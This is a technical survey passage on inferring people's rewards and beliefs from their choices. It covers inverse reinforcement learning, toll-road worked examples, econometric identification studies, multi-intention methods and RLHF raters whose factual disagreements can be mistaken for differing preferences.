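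The limits on probabilities also rule out some values of $u$. Since $d_i$ is the difference between two probabilities, it must lie between $-1$ and 1, so two commuters' beliefs can differ by at most 2 and their log-odds by at most $2|u|$. The neighbours' log-odds differ by 1.6, so $u$ can't be between $-0.8$ and 0.8. If the group gains a commuter who takes the toll road on 95% of mornings, a log-odds of about 3, the excluded range grows to between $-1.8$ and 1.8. Adding people can therefore raise the lower limit on how much the group cares about punctuality, but it can't set an upper limit. It also can't show whether the group wants to be early or late, because reversing the sign of $u$ and of every belief leaves all the choices the same.

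The observer needs a further assumption to determine the sign. For example, if nobody enjoys paying the toll and nobody thinks the toll road is slower, a commuter who takes it more than half the time must want to be on time.

### Counting unknowns in larger problems

As the number of states grows, the number of unknown beliefs grows much faster than the number of choice probabilities. Each person added to the group contributes $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ independent choice probabilities, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. She also adds $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|(|\mathcal{S}|-1)$ unknown beliefs, because for every state and action she assigns a probability to every possible next state, and these must add up to one. With 100 states and 4 actions, each person adds 300 choice probabilities and 39,600 unknown beliefs. The shared reward adds only 400 unknowns for the whole group,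 so with ten people the observer must infer 396,400 unknowns from 3,000 choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust make a similar count for one person and conclude that behaviour can't determine rewards and beliefs together without further restrictions.

A unique answer requires at least as many observed numbers as unknowns, but having that many doesn't guarantee one, as the case of commuters who all hold the same known belief shows. With too few observed numbers, the observer can't recover all the rewards and beliefs, but might still be able to recover the reward alone.

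An observer who does not know a person's beliefs cannot determine her rewards from her behaviour, because a change in the reward can be offset by a change in her beliefs in the choice equation. Suppose that states are worth between 0 and 10 to her, that $\gamma = 0.9$, and that she expects some action to lead to a state worth 6 on average. The discounted future then contributes 5.4 to the action's score. If the observer assumes a reward that is 1 higher and a more pessimistic belief about where the action leads, so that the future contributes only 4.4, her score and behaviour stay the same. The observer can raise the assumed reward by up to 5.4, where she must be certain of ending up in the worst state, or lower it by up to 3.6, where she must be certain of ending up in the best.

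The observer can slightly change the reward for each state and action separately, and adjust each person's beliefs to compensate. So every reward close enough to the true one fits the whole group perfectly, as long as nobody is certain that an action will lead to her best or worst state. When the observer knew people's beliefs, data from a second person could determine the reward up to a single constant, but with unknown beliefs, all 400 rewards in the example can still vary independently within some range. Each new person may narrow that range, since the reward has to fit her too, but no finite number of people with this kind of uncertainty can reduce it to a single value.

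People's choices still rule out some rewards. If the reward were the same everywhere, a person would choose at random no matter what she believed. So if anyone in the group doesn't choose at random, the reward they share can't be the same everywhere.

### Asking people instead

*Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) credits Charles Manski with pointing out in 1993 that the same choices can be consistent with many combinations of expectations and preferences. An economist can estimate people's preferences by assuming that their expectations are correct, but the choices alone can't show whether that assumption is right. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Manski argued for collecting data on what people expect and using it alongside their choices.

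Economists have since done this in several fields. An and colleagues mention a study of saving that used people's forecasts of their retirement age, their lifespan and future Social Security rules, and a study of smoking that used smokers' estimates of how long they would live. But such surveys are scarce, and nobody can question the people in a historical dataset. Researchers without survey answers need some other restriction on beliefs or rewards.

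### Knowing the beliefs of a few people

In the toll-road example, two suitable outside facts are enough to work out everyone's beliefs, because the choices leave only $u$ and $c$ undetermined, however many commuters there are. If the observer knows the beliefs of the two neighbours, their choices give $u = 4$ and $c = 1$. The third commuter's log-odds of 0.2 then imply that she believes the advantage is $(0.2 + 1)/4 = 0.3$. Knowing one neighbour's belief and the value of $c$ would also be enough. Knowing $c$ alone would not, since the three explanations at the start of this section all had $c = 1$.

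The drawback is that the observer can no longer use the third commuter's choices to test whether she shares the others' preferences. Her belief is now unknown, and any log-odds between $-5$ and 3 corresponds to some possible belief. Suppose she believes in an advantage of only 0.1 but minds the toll less than the others, with $c = 0.2$. Her log-odds are still $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$, so the observer wrongly concludes that she believes in an advantage of 0.3. Any mistake about the two neighbours' beliefs also carries over to the beliefs inferred for everyone else.

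This approach recovers less in larger problems. Two people with known beliefs are still enough to identify the shared reward up to a constant if they satisfy the rank condition. But even an observer who knows the reward can't work out a third person's 39,600 beliefs from 300 choice probabilities.

### Assuming that errors average out

Magnac and Thesmar assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This assumption is too strong for people who have the same preferences and face the same roads but behave differently. A weaker assumption is that individuals make mistakes, but that these cancel out across the group.

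Suppose there are several toll roads with the same toll, and the observer has measured the true advantage $D_j$ of each road $j$. If errors average to zero on every road, the commuters' mean log-odds for road $j$ are

$$\bar{\ell}_j = u D_j - c$$

Two roads are enough to solve for $u$ and $c$. If the roads' true advantages are 0.4 and 0.2, and the mean log-odds are 0.6 and $-0.2$, then $u = 4$ and $c = 1$. The observer doesn't need to know what any individual believes. Adding people also helps here, because their errors cancel more completely in a larger group.

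The observer does, however, need to see individuals' choices, not just the total traffic. Suppose that half the commuters believe the toll road's advantage is 0.9 and the other half believe it is 0.1. Their log-odds of taking it are 2.6 and $-0.6$, with a mean of 1. But on a given morning 93% of the first group and 35% of the second take the toll road, or 64% overall, which corresponds to log-odds of only about 0.6.

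A larger problem is that people may all be wrong in the same direction. If everyone overestimates each road's advantage by half, they act as if the advantages were 0.6 and 0.3, and their mean log-odds become 1.4 and 0.2. The observer, who still uses 0.4 and 0.2, concludes that $u = 6$ instead of 4. Observing more people only makes this wrong estimate more precise. If everyone instead adds 0.1 to each road's advantage, the observer gets the right $u$ but estimates $c$ as 0.6 instead of 1. The effect of a shared error therefore depends on its form, which the observer can't learn from these choices.

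Such shared errors do occur. An and colleagues report that Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2017) found that people's beliefs about their own mortality differ substantially from official statistics, which leads young people to save 30% too little and retirees to spend their savings 15% more slowly. An observer who assumed that errors cancel within each age group would probably conclude that young people care too little about their future.

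According to Manski, people's expectations might still be accurate because each generation can learn from the one before. But he also noted that this fails if the world has changed in the meantime, or if people can't fully observe what happened to their predecessors.

### Describing each person's beliefs with a few numbers

The observer may be unable to find $u$ even if she assumes that people's beliefs differ in only a few respects. For example, she might assume that each commuter exaggerates or understates every road's advantage $D_j$ by a personal factor $m_i$, and so believes it is $m_i D_j$. The commuter's log-odds are then $m_i u D_j - c$. With 50 commuters and 10 roads, there are 500 log-odds and only 52 unknowns (the 50 factors, $u$ and $c$), but doubling $u$ while halving every $m_i$ leaves all the log-odds unchanged.

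If each commuter instead adds her own number $b_i$ to every road's advantage, one commuter is enough to find $u$, even though there are just as many unknowns. Her log-odds are $u D_j + u b_i - c$, so comparing her choices on two roads gives $u$. The observer still can't find $c$, because a general dislike of tolls has the same effect as general pessimism about toll roads.

The data can help decide between these two models. Under the first, some commuters respond more strongly than others to differences between roads, while under the second they all respond equally strongly. But neither pattern proves the model that predicts it. For example, if everyone exaggerates by the same factor, they will all respond equally strongly, and an observer using the second model will get the wrong $u$.

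A restriction of this kind may be more useful in sequential problems. If two people on Rolland and colleagues' grid disagree only about how slippery it is, each has one unknown belief instead of 39,600. The observer can try different pairs of slip chances and keep those for which some shared reward fits both people. With known beliefs, the equations for that grid impose 201 conditions on the two people's choices that do not depend on the reward. The observer could use these conditions to look for the two unknown slip chances, although someone would still have to check that only one pair satisfies them. The result would also depend on slipperiness being the only disagreement.

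### Using changes over time

In their main method, An and colleagues assume that a person's rewards and beliefs stay the same as she approaches a deadline, such as retirement. Her choices still change because she has less future left to plan for. They don't need survey answers or a formula for people's errors.

With $\lambda = 1$, and with $t$ marking the date, the choice equation for two actions $a$ and $b$ gives

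$$\log \frac{\pi_t(a|s)}{\pi_t(b|s)} = r(s,a) - r(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T(s'|s,a) - T(s'|s,b)\big]\, v_{t+1}(s')$$

The rewards on the right do not depend on the date, so they cancel when the observer subtracts the equation for one date from the equation for another. The result depends only on the person's beliefs and on how her values change.

A simple version has two states, low and high household income, and a woman who decides each year whether to work. In her last year before retirement, working can't affect her future income, so her choices depend only on how she feels about working now. Suppose her log-odds of working on a low income are $-0.5$ that year and were 0.4 the year before. Her preferences haven't changed, so the difference of 0.9 must come from how she thought working would affect her future income. If the observer has worked out that entering the final year with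 a high income was worth 5 more to her than entering it with a low one, and $\gamma = 0.9$, then she must have believed that working raised her chance of a high income by $0.9/(0.9 \times 5) = 0.2$. To work out the figure of 5, the observer needs her choices in the final year and an anchor, such as the reward for staying at home at each income level.

An and colleagues' procedure doesn't require data from the final period, but it needs fewer periods of data if the final one is included. They assume that the analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the unseen influences on choice.

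The most doubtful assumption is that beliefs don't change. Over several years, a woman may well learn how much working affects her income. An and colleagues point out that surveys often ask people for their expectations only once, but this doesn't show that the answers would stay the same. Rewards may change too. If she comes to enjoy her job less as she gets older, an observer who assumes that her rewards are fixed will misread the change as evidence about her beliefs.

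When there is no deadline, people in the same state make the same choices year after year, so the observer has nothing to compare. An and colleagues therefore use an additional variable that affects the reward linearly and whose behaviour over time the observer knows. A toll that rises and falls according to a published formula might be one example. As the toll changes, it alters the value of the future by an amount the observer can calculate. This gives the observer different choices to compare, as the passage of time does when there is a deadline. But commuters must understand the formula too. If they are wrong about future tolls, the observer will draw the wrong conclusions about their other beliefs.

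An and colleagues also extend their method to groups of people with different beliefs, different preferences or both, as long as the group consists of a limited number of types. They first recover each type's choice probabilities and then apply the method to each type separately. Observing more people lets the observer estimate these probabilities more accurately, but the observer still has to use the change in each type's choices to separate beliefs from rewards. Different types don't have to share any preferences.

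Using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American household survey, An and colleagues found that women on low incomes overestimated the chance that their household income would rise, while those on high incomes overestimated the chance that it would fall. They calculated that with accurate expectations, women on low and medium incomes would be more likely to work and those on high incomes less likely. They inferred these beliefs from the women's work decisions, so the finding depends on the assumption that neither beliefs nor preferences changed over time.

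### Using a rival's position

Firms also have to act on beliefs about each other. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2015), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, studied retail chains that decide where to open stores without knowing where their competitors will open theirs. Their method relies on an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable affects a firm's beliefs but doesn't directly affect its profits. Here the variable is the competitor's network of stores in the previous year. That network affects what the competitor is likely to do next, because opening a store is costly and is cheaper near existing stores. The paper assumes that the network has no direct effect on the other chain's profit.

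In a simplified single-period version, a chain's log-odds of opening a store in a market are $\alpha - \kappa B$. Here $B$ is the probability the chain assigns to the competitor being in that market, $\alpha$ is the appeal of having the market to itself, and $\kappa$ is how much competition would reduce that appeal. This has the same form as the commuters' equation, with markets in place of people. Under the exclusion restriction, the observer can use the same $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ for otherwise similar markets at different distances from the competitor's stores.

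The observer still needs to know some of the beliefs. Aguirregabiria and Magesan assume that chains have accurate beliefs about markets near the competitor's existing network, and they leave beliefs about more distant markets unrestricted. Suppose the competitor opens in two nearby markets with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the chain's log-odds there are 0.6 and $-1.2$. Then $\kappa = 3$ and $\alpha = 1.2$. If the chain's log-odds in a distant market are $-0.3$, it must think the competitor has a 0.5 chance of opening there. If the real chance is 0.9, the chain's belief is too low by 0.4.

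An analyst who assumed that the chain was right about all three markets would fit a line through log-odds of 0.6, $-1.2$ and $-0.3$ at probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and estimate $\kappa$ at about 1.9. The analyst would conclude that the chain did not mind competition very much, when in fact the chain had failed to expect it. Aguirregabiria and Magesan found the same pattern in their data. They report significant evidence of biased beliefs, and their estimate of the effect of competition was substantially smaller when they imposed unbiased beliefs.

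They also show that the exclusion restriction can be used to test whether beliefs are accurate without knowing any of them. In the simplified version, this follows from the earlier result about the spacing of beliefs. On the log-odds scale, the chain's belief about the distant market is halfway between its beliefs about the other two, but the real probability of 0.9 is not between 0.2 and 0.8, so its beliefs can't all be right. But a chain that exaggerated every probability by the same factor would pass this test, because the relative spacing of its beliefs would be correct.

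*Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2020) lists studies that found biased beliefs in new or recently deregulated industries, including American telecommunications, British electricity and the early years of fast food in Britain, which Aguirregabiria studied with Magesan. These findings give some reason to expect more mistakes about unfamiliar markets. They make it plausible that a chain knows its competitor better where the competitor is already established, but they don't show that the chain's beliefs there are exactly right. The exclusion restriction could also fail, for instance if a competitor's older stores had already won local customers' loyalty.

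### When the reward is known

The remaining option is to find people whose reward the observer already knows, such as the tennis servers mentioned earlier, who presumably want to win the game. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) used data on the direction of professional players' serves from the Match Charting Project, an online database that volunteers compile. A server can aim to the receiver's left or right, or at the body.

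The scoring rules determine how each point changes the score, so Anderson and colleagues only had to infer the server's beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely he is to win the rally if it does. These probabilities can depend on the score and on the directions of recent serves, so a model without further restrictions would need thousands of parameters for each pair of players. There were typically only 100 to 200 service games per pair. Anderson and colleagues therefore described each server's beliefs about a particular opponent with 32 parameters, and added one more for the noise in his choices.

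Anderson and colleagues' main analysis covered ten pairings of six leading male players, among them Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. The estimated noise was very small, so the model could explain why a server varied his serves only if he thought the different directions were about equally good. Under the inferred beliefs, the chances of winning were therefore much more equal across directions than in the record of points won and lost. For example, Djokovic aimed 41% of his first serves to Nadal's left and 43% to his right, though the record suggested that he should generally have aimed to the right, at Nadal's backhand. Anderson and colleagues calculated that if Djokovic had chosen the best directions and Nadal had played the same way, Djokovic's chance of winning a service game would have risen from 83% to about 94%. They attribute such shortfalls mainly to mistaken beliefs, because the players'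 choices were close to optimal given the beliefs the model inferred.

However, even if we know that a player wants to win, we may not know how far ahead he plans. Anderson and colleagues compared models in which servers try to win the whole game, the current point, or just the current serve. The whole-game model fitted best for only one of the ten pairs, the point model for four and the serve model for three. A purely descriptive model fitted best for the other two. Assuming the wrong goal also led to wrong estimates of servers' beliefs. When Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers planned for the whole game, the inferred beliefs were usually far too pessimistic. For example, Nadal was inferred to believe that he had a 64% chance of winning a service game against Federer, when he actually won about 79%. Assuming that he planned only for the current point raised the estimate to 81%.

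Anderson and colleagues also fitted the same 32 parameters to both the directions of the serves and their results, so the estimated beliefs are a compromise between what would explain the servers' choices and what really happened. This probably makes the servers look better informed than they would if the estimates used only their choices.

A server may also vary his serves for a reason the model leaves out. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that if he always chose the best direction, the receiver would eventually notice and adapt. In their model, a server who mixes his serves to prevent this would look like one who thinks all directions are equally good. They partly address this by calculating strategies that still vary the direction and are therefore harder for a receiver to detect. These strategies also won significantly more games than the ones the players were using, so a wish to stay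 unpredictable is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

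## Assuming shared beliefs and individual rewards instead

Most algorithms that infer rewards from several people assume that everyone has the same beliefs and let the rewards differ. The analyst works out the true probabilities of events in the world and assumes that everyone plans with them. In the toll-road example, commuter $i$ has log-odds of $d\,u_i - c_i$, with one $d$ for the whole group.

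If the analyst is right about the shared beliefs, inferring the group's rewards becomes a separate problem for each person. Each problem has the usual ambiguity of one free number per state, which researchers often remove by writing the reward as a weighted sum of a few features. Other people's data can't remove it, because people with the same beliefs and patience all have the same ambiguity. Pooling can still help when the analyst has only a short record of each person, because knowing what people tend to want makes it easier to interpret.

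### Learning what people usually want

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, treated each person's reward as a draw from a population distribution, which their method learns along with the individual rewards. This is a form of partial pooling. If the method has data on a commuter from only three mornings, its estimate of how much she values punctuality stays close to the group's average. After three hundred mornings, the estimate depends almost entirely on her own choices.

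In this model, people share the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but each has her own reward and noise level. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf fixed the scale of the rewards by requiring each person's to be non-negative and add up to one across the states. To fit the model, a computer draws many candidate populations at random. From each candidate it draws a reward and a noise level for every person, then gives the candidate more weight the better those draws predict what everyone did.

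They tested it on randomly generated decision problems with up to 20 simulated people, each with her own reward and a single record of 50 steps. For comparison, they ran an older version of the method that assumed one reward for everybody. The older version found better policies than the ones the simulated people were following, but the new version's were better still. As the number of people grew, the new version improved while the older one slowly got worse.

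The simulated people had different rewards and all knew the true dynamics, so the experiment favoured the assumption of shared beliefs and individual rewards. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf hoped that researchers would use such methods to study the motives of people and animals in behavioural experiments, and they describe experts as differing in their "preferences and biases". If one of those biases is a mistaken belief about what an action does, the model can only represent it as a difference in that person's reward or noise level.

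### Sorting people into types

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, assumed that people fall into a small number of types, each with its own reward. Much of the earlier work on learning from several experts gave them all the same reward and let them differ only in reliability. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had surveillance in mind. Some people in a railway station are there to travel and others to meet someone, and a camera records what they do but not which group they belong to.

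The method uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. It first uses a guess at each type's reward to calculate the probability that each recorded path came from each type. It then re-estimates each type's reward from all the paths, weighting each path by the probability that it came from that type. The types share one known transition function and one list of features, and differ only in their feature weights.

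In the first test of the clustering, one simulated walker avoided puddles while crossing a small grid, and another ignored them. The method received 12 unlabelled paths, five from the first walker and seven from the second, and could use up to five types. It found two distinct policies and three duplicates, and sorted the clear paths correctly. One path could have come from either walker, and after one round the method gave it a 0.3 probability of coming from the walker who avoided puddles.

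The second test used a driving simulator and four kinds of driver, from a safe one to one who hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. The aim was to infer a new driver's goals from ten seconds to two minutes of driving. Sorting the earlier drivers into types worked better than either ignoring them or treating all the data as coming from one driver. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues concluded that mixing data from several experts is undesirable. This is consistent with pooling people who share a reward, because these drivers had different goals and the method that mixed them assumed they shared one.

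One human subject acted out all four driving styles, so the four "drivers" understood the car's handling in the same way. People in a real railway station are much less likely to share the same beliefs. A traveller who misreads the departure board and waits in the wrong place behaves like someone who came to meet a friend, so a method that assumes shared beliefs will probably group him with people meeting friends.

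With EM, the analyst must choose the maximum number of types in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removes this requirement with a Dirichlet process mixture, in which the number of types can grow with the data. When the algorithm reconsiders a person's path, it may propose starting a new type or moving the path to an existing one, with a probability that rises with the number of paths already there. It is more likely to accept the proposal if the proposed type's reward explains the path better than the current type's. Everyone still shares the same transition probabilities, and people within a type share a reward.

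Choi and Kim compared the methods on another simulated highway, using three short records from each of three drivers. They measured how much value a driver would lose, under her true reward, by following the best policy for the estimated reward.

| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Each record analysed separately | 0.52 |
| EM, at most three types | 4.53 |
| EM, at most six types | 0.89 |
| Dirichlet process mixture | 0.35 |

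EM did worst when limited to three types, the true number, because it tended to settle on a poor grouping that no small change could improve. Analysing each record separately beat both versions of EM here, so grouping people by their rewards is worth doing only if the algorithm finds roughly the right groups.

Choi and Kim also recorded four people playing the video game Mario Bros, three times each. One was an expert, one collected coins and avoided killing enemies, one did the reverse, and one ignored both and ran for the finish. The mixture model found five types and, by their count, misplaced one of the 12 games, assigning one of the coin collector's games to the expert. The estimated rewards matched the styles. For example, the coin collector's type got a weight of 1.00 for collecting a coin and $-0.81$ for killing an enemy.

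A player might also avoid enemies because she expects to lose the fight. Choi and Kim describe their expert as "good at" collecting coins and killing enemies, which refers to skill. Skill is part of the dynamics here, since it determines what happens after a player decides to attack. A cautious beginner who wants to kill more enemies could get the same negative weight as a player who dislikes killing them.

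Later methods made the rewards more flexible. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a neural network with one part that all types share and another part for each type, and adds types as needed to fit the data. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models how people switch between a fixed number of rewards. One version works without knowing the environment's transition probabilities in advance, but the model still doesn't include separate beliefs for each person.

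Researchers have also applied the approach to education. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes how Yang and colleagues (2020) used EM to sort students into subtypes based on 17 features of their behaviour. It also notes that most methods of this kind can't handle large continuous state spaces. Beliefs matter here too, because a student who never asks for a hint may want to solve the problem alone or may think the hints are useless, and a teacher would respond differently in each case.

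### Sharing constraints as well as beliefs

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) again assumes that the transition probabilities are known and the same for everyone. It adds a shared set of forbidden states, which the method has to discover, and gives each type of person its own preference weights. Drivers, for example, have different priorities but face the same walls and traffic laws.

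The method sorts paths into types by EM, as before, and also looks for forbidden states among those that nobody entered. If one of these states lies on a route that both types should find attractive, declaring it forbidden makes the observed paths more probable, because it explains why nobody entered that state. The method keeps adding forbidden states until the improvement falls below a threshold.

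In the experiments, two simulated experts crossed a grid of grass, rocks and water. One preferred grass and the other rocks, and neither could enter the water. The method recovered both preferences and located the water from ten paths by each expert. Its error in identifying forbidden states was 0.027 on a five-by-five grid, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume all the experts want the same thing.

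Letting preferences differ probably explains little of that improvement. When Shah and colleagues reran their method with a single preference type, the average error over 50 repetitions was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two types. The results varied between repetitions by more than either average. Two types fit the paths only slightly better. This makes sense, because both experts avoided the water and the differences between them were little help in finding it.

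The method also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because nobody had visited them. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the method will treat cells that people merely dislike as forbidden. A shared false belief could have the same effect. If every commuter avoids a bridge because they all think it is about to collapse, the method may conclude that the bridge is closed. The analyst also has to choose the number of types beforehand, and the method can't represent a rule that people sometimes break, such as a speed limit.

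Shah and colleagues hope to apply the method to cancer treatment, where the same clinical guidelines apply to every patient, but some prefer a longer life and others a more comfortable one. A patient may also refuse chemotherapy because she overestimates its side effects. A model that assumes every patient has accurate beliefs would overestimate how much she values comfort, and a treatment plan based on that estimate would reflect her mistaken belief.

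### When the shared beliefs are unknown

Suppose an observer knows that people agree about the world but doesn't know what they believe. Adding people can now help in a way that it couldn't when beliefs were individual. With 100 states and 4 actions there are still 39,600 unknown beliefs, but the whole group has only one set of them. If the reward is a weighted sum of five features, each person supplies 300 choice probabilities and adds only five unknowns, a net gain of 295. The observations catch up with the unknowns when

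$$300n \geq 39{,}600 + 5n$$

which requires $n = 135$ people. With a shared reward and individual beliefs, by contrast, every new person widens the gap.

The number of people needed depends heavily on how simple the rewards are. With 200 features it rises to 396, and with 300 or more no group is large enough.

Even 135 people may not be enough for a unique answer. Suppose 100 commuters each choose between a free road and ten toll roads, one comparison at a time. Everyone agrees on the advantage $d_j$ of toll road $j$, but the observer doesn't know it. The toll $t_j$ is public. Each commuter has her own value of punctuality $u_i$ and her own dislike $c_i$ of each unit of toll, so her log-odds are

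$$\ell_{ij} = d_j u_i - c_i t_j$$

The observer has 1,000 log-odds and only 210 unknowns, but doubling every $d_j$ and halving every $u_i$ changes nobody's choices. The observer can also overestimate how fast everyone thinks expensive roads are, by adding $0.01\,t_j$ to each advantage, and cancel the effect by adding $0.01\,u_i$ to each commuter's dislike of tolls.

Both changes preserve the ratios between people's values of punctuality, so the observer can learn that one commuter cares about punctuality three times as much as another, but not how much either cares. Because the commuters share their beliefs, asking one of them for their beliefs about two of the roads would usually be enough to recover everyone's preferences. The exception is when the advantage is in the same proportion to the toll on both roads.

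All of this depends on restricting the rewards. Otherwise, the observer can choose any beliefs for the group and any value function for each person, and the choice equation will still give a reward that fits that person's behaviour.

Rawat and Rust describe a trivial estimator that sets every $v_i$ to zero. A person with the resulting reward values all states equally, so it makes no difference to her where an action leads, and her choices are consistent with any beliefs. Even if a thousand people share beliefs, their choices give no information about those beliefs when each person has her own trivial reward. Counting unknowns also suggests that adding people doesn't help, since each person with an unrestricted reward adds 400 unknowns and only 300 choice probabilities.

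### Mistaking beliefs for preferences

The two neighbours from the toll-road example both have $u = 4$ and $c = 1$, and their log-odds of 1 and $-0.6$ differ only because they believe in advantages of 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose an analyst knows that $c = 1$ for both and assumes that both believe in an advantage of 0.3. The equations become

$$0.3u_1 - 1 = 1, \qquad 0.3u_2 - 1 = -0.6$$

The analyst gets $u_1 = 6.67$ and $u_2 = 1.33$ and concludes that one woman cares five times as much about punctuality as the other.

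These estimates fit both women's behaviour perfectly, and some forecasts based on them will be right. If a higher toll raises $c$ to 2, the first woman will take the toll road on half of mornings, as the analyst predicts. This forecast is right because her choice depends on the product of $d$ and $u$, which the analyst has correct even though both factors are wrong.

The forecasts fail when beliefs change. If the road authority convinces both women that the advantage is 0.5, each will take the toll road on 73% of mornings, but the analyst will predict 91% for the first and 42% for the second. The analyst may also conclude that the second woman hardly minds being late and advise against telling her anything, even though better information would double her use of the road.

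Partial pooling can hide the error at first. With only a few mornings of data on each woman, a population model keeps both estimates near the group average of 4, which happens to be correct. As the data build up, the estimates move away from the truth towards 6.67 and 1.33. Their average is right only because the assumed belief, 0.3, is the average of the women's real beliefs. If the road's true advantage is 0.1 and the analyst assumes that both women know it, the estimates are 20 and 4, with an average of 12.

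Assuming shared beliefs is safer for regular users of a road, who will probably come to agree about how long the journey takes, than for patients considering a treatment they will each have only once.

### Raters who disagree about the facts

The same confusion can arise when people rate a language model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that scores each answer to predict which one a rater will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) explains that the standard procedure fits one reward model to everyone's pooled judgments, and cites evidence that majority voting among raters can under-represent some social groups.

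Many researchers have responded to disagreement by letting rewards differ between people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a growing literature that proposes personalised reward models and models that predict a distribution of rewards, on the view that disagreement may reflect legitimate differences in values. Disagreement can have other causes too. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) attributes differing answers on subjective tasks to people's "experiences, preferences, and beliefs", and some of the variation to noise.

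The numbers from the toll-road example also apply to two raters comparing a long answer to a medical question with a short one. Let $d$ be how much more likely a rater thinks the long answer is to be correct, $u$ how much she values correctness, and $c$ how much she dislikes the extra reading. Both raters have $u = 4$ and $c = 1$, but the first has $d = 0.5$ and the second has $d = 0.1$. The first will choose the long answer 73% of the time and the second 35%. A personalised model that assumes $d = 0.3$ for both will estimate that the second rater values correctness much less than the first does.

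That conclusion would change which answer the language model gives her. Suppose the model can establish that a long answer really is 0.5 more likely to be correct than a short one. She would want the long answer, because by her own values it is worth $4 \times 0.5 - 1 = 1$ more than the short one. But the difference by her estimated values is $1.33 \times 0.5 - 1 = -0.33$, so the model would give her the short one.

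A reward model usually has no explicit term for a rater's beliefs. It learns scores whose differences predict her choices, and these scores are closer to $Q_i$, which includes what she expects of each answer, than to $r_i$. This is harmless unless she is wrong about the answers, in which case the model treats her mistake as part of her preferences.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives examples of both kinds of disagreement. One user likes a detailed answer that another finds too long, and there may be no single correct preference between them. Raters also sometimes prefer a wrong answer because it is fluent, and the textbook recommends fact-checking and expert raters for such cases. A rater who picks a long, fluent answer could like the detail or could be mistaking fluency for correctness. Asking her how likely she thinks each answer is to be correct would help distinguish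 the two, just as a survey of the commuters would supply the missing 0.5 and 0.1.

A model can predict disagreement between raters more accurately without showing what causes it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model that produces a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. On a dataset in which several people rated the same answers, the predicted distributions were more likely to have separate peaks where the raters were more divided. Two peaks could mean that the raters want different things, or that half of them believe a false claim in the answer.

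*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that before developers personalise a reward model, they should check whether the raters have stable preferences, because many ratings may not express a real preference. Mistaken beliefs complicate that check, because a rater who changes her rating after learning that an answer was wrong will look inconsistent, even though she may have wanted accurate answers all along.

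## Hierarchical models in which both rewards and beliefs vary

An analyst who doesn't want to assume shared preferences or beliefs can let both differ and try to learn from the data how much each varies. The usual tool is a hierarchical model, which has one set of equations for individuals and another for the population they come from. The methods in the previous section that learn a population distribution of rewards are already hierarchical. Letting beliefs vary too adds a second distribution.

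Each person $i$ has reward parameters $\theta_i$, such as her weights on a list of features, and belief parameters $\phi_i$, which determine her internal dynamics. The model treats both as random draws from the population:

$$\theta_i \sim N(\mu_\theta, \Sigma_\theta), \qquad \phi_i \sim N(\mu_\phi, \Sigma_\phi)$$

Here $N$ is the normal distribution, $\mu$ is its mean and $\Sigma$ describes its spread. The two draws are independent, so modeling a population in which preferences and beliefs are correlated would require an extra parameter. Each person then plans with her own reward and beliefs, and makes soft-optimal choices with probabilities $\pi(a|s;\theta_i,\phi_i)$.

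To find how probable the whole dataset is, the analyst averages over all the parameters each person might have and multiplies across people:

$$p(\text{data}) = \prod_i \iint \Big[\prod_t \pi(a_{it}|s_{it};\theta,\phi)\Big]\, p(\theta|\mu_\theta,\Sigma_\theta)\, p(\phi|\mu_\phi,\Sigma_\phi)\, d\theta\, d\phi$$

For the commuters, assume that everyone's dislike of the toll is $c = 1$ and that the analyst knows this. The values they place on punctuality, $u_i$, have mean $\mu_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u$, and their beliefs, $d_i$, have mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$. As $\sigma_u$ goes to zero, everyone has the same $u$, and the model reduces to the shared-preference case. As $\sigma_d$ goes to zero, it reduces to the shared-belief case. If both are very large, the analyst learns almost nothing about any one commuter from the population and has to study each of them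 alone.

### One estimation cycle

The integrals rarely have a formula, so a computer usually explores the possible parameters by trial and error. A common procedure repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. For each person, propose new values of $\theta_i$ and $\phi_i$ close to the current ones.
2. Solve her planning problem under the proposed reward and beliefs.
3. Calculate how probable her recorded choices are under the resulting policy, and how common such parameters are in the population. Accept or reject the proposal by comparing both figures with those for the current values.
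4. After doing this for everyone, update the population's means and spreads to suit the current individual values.

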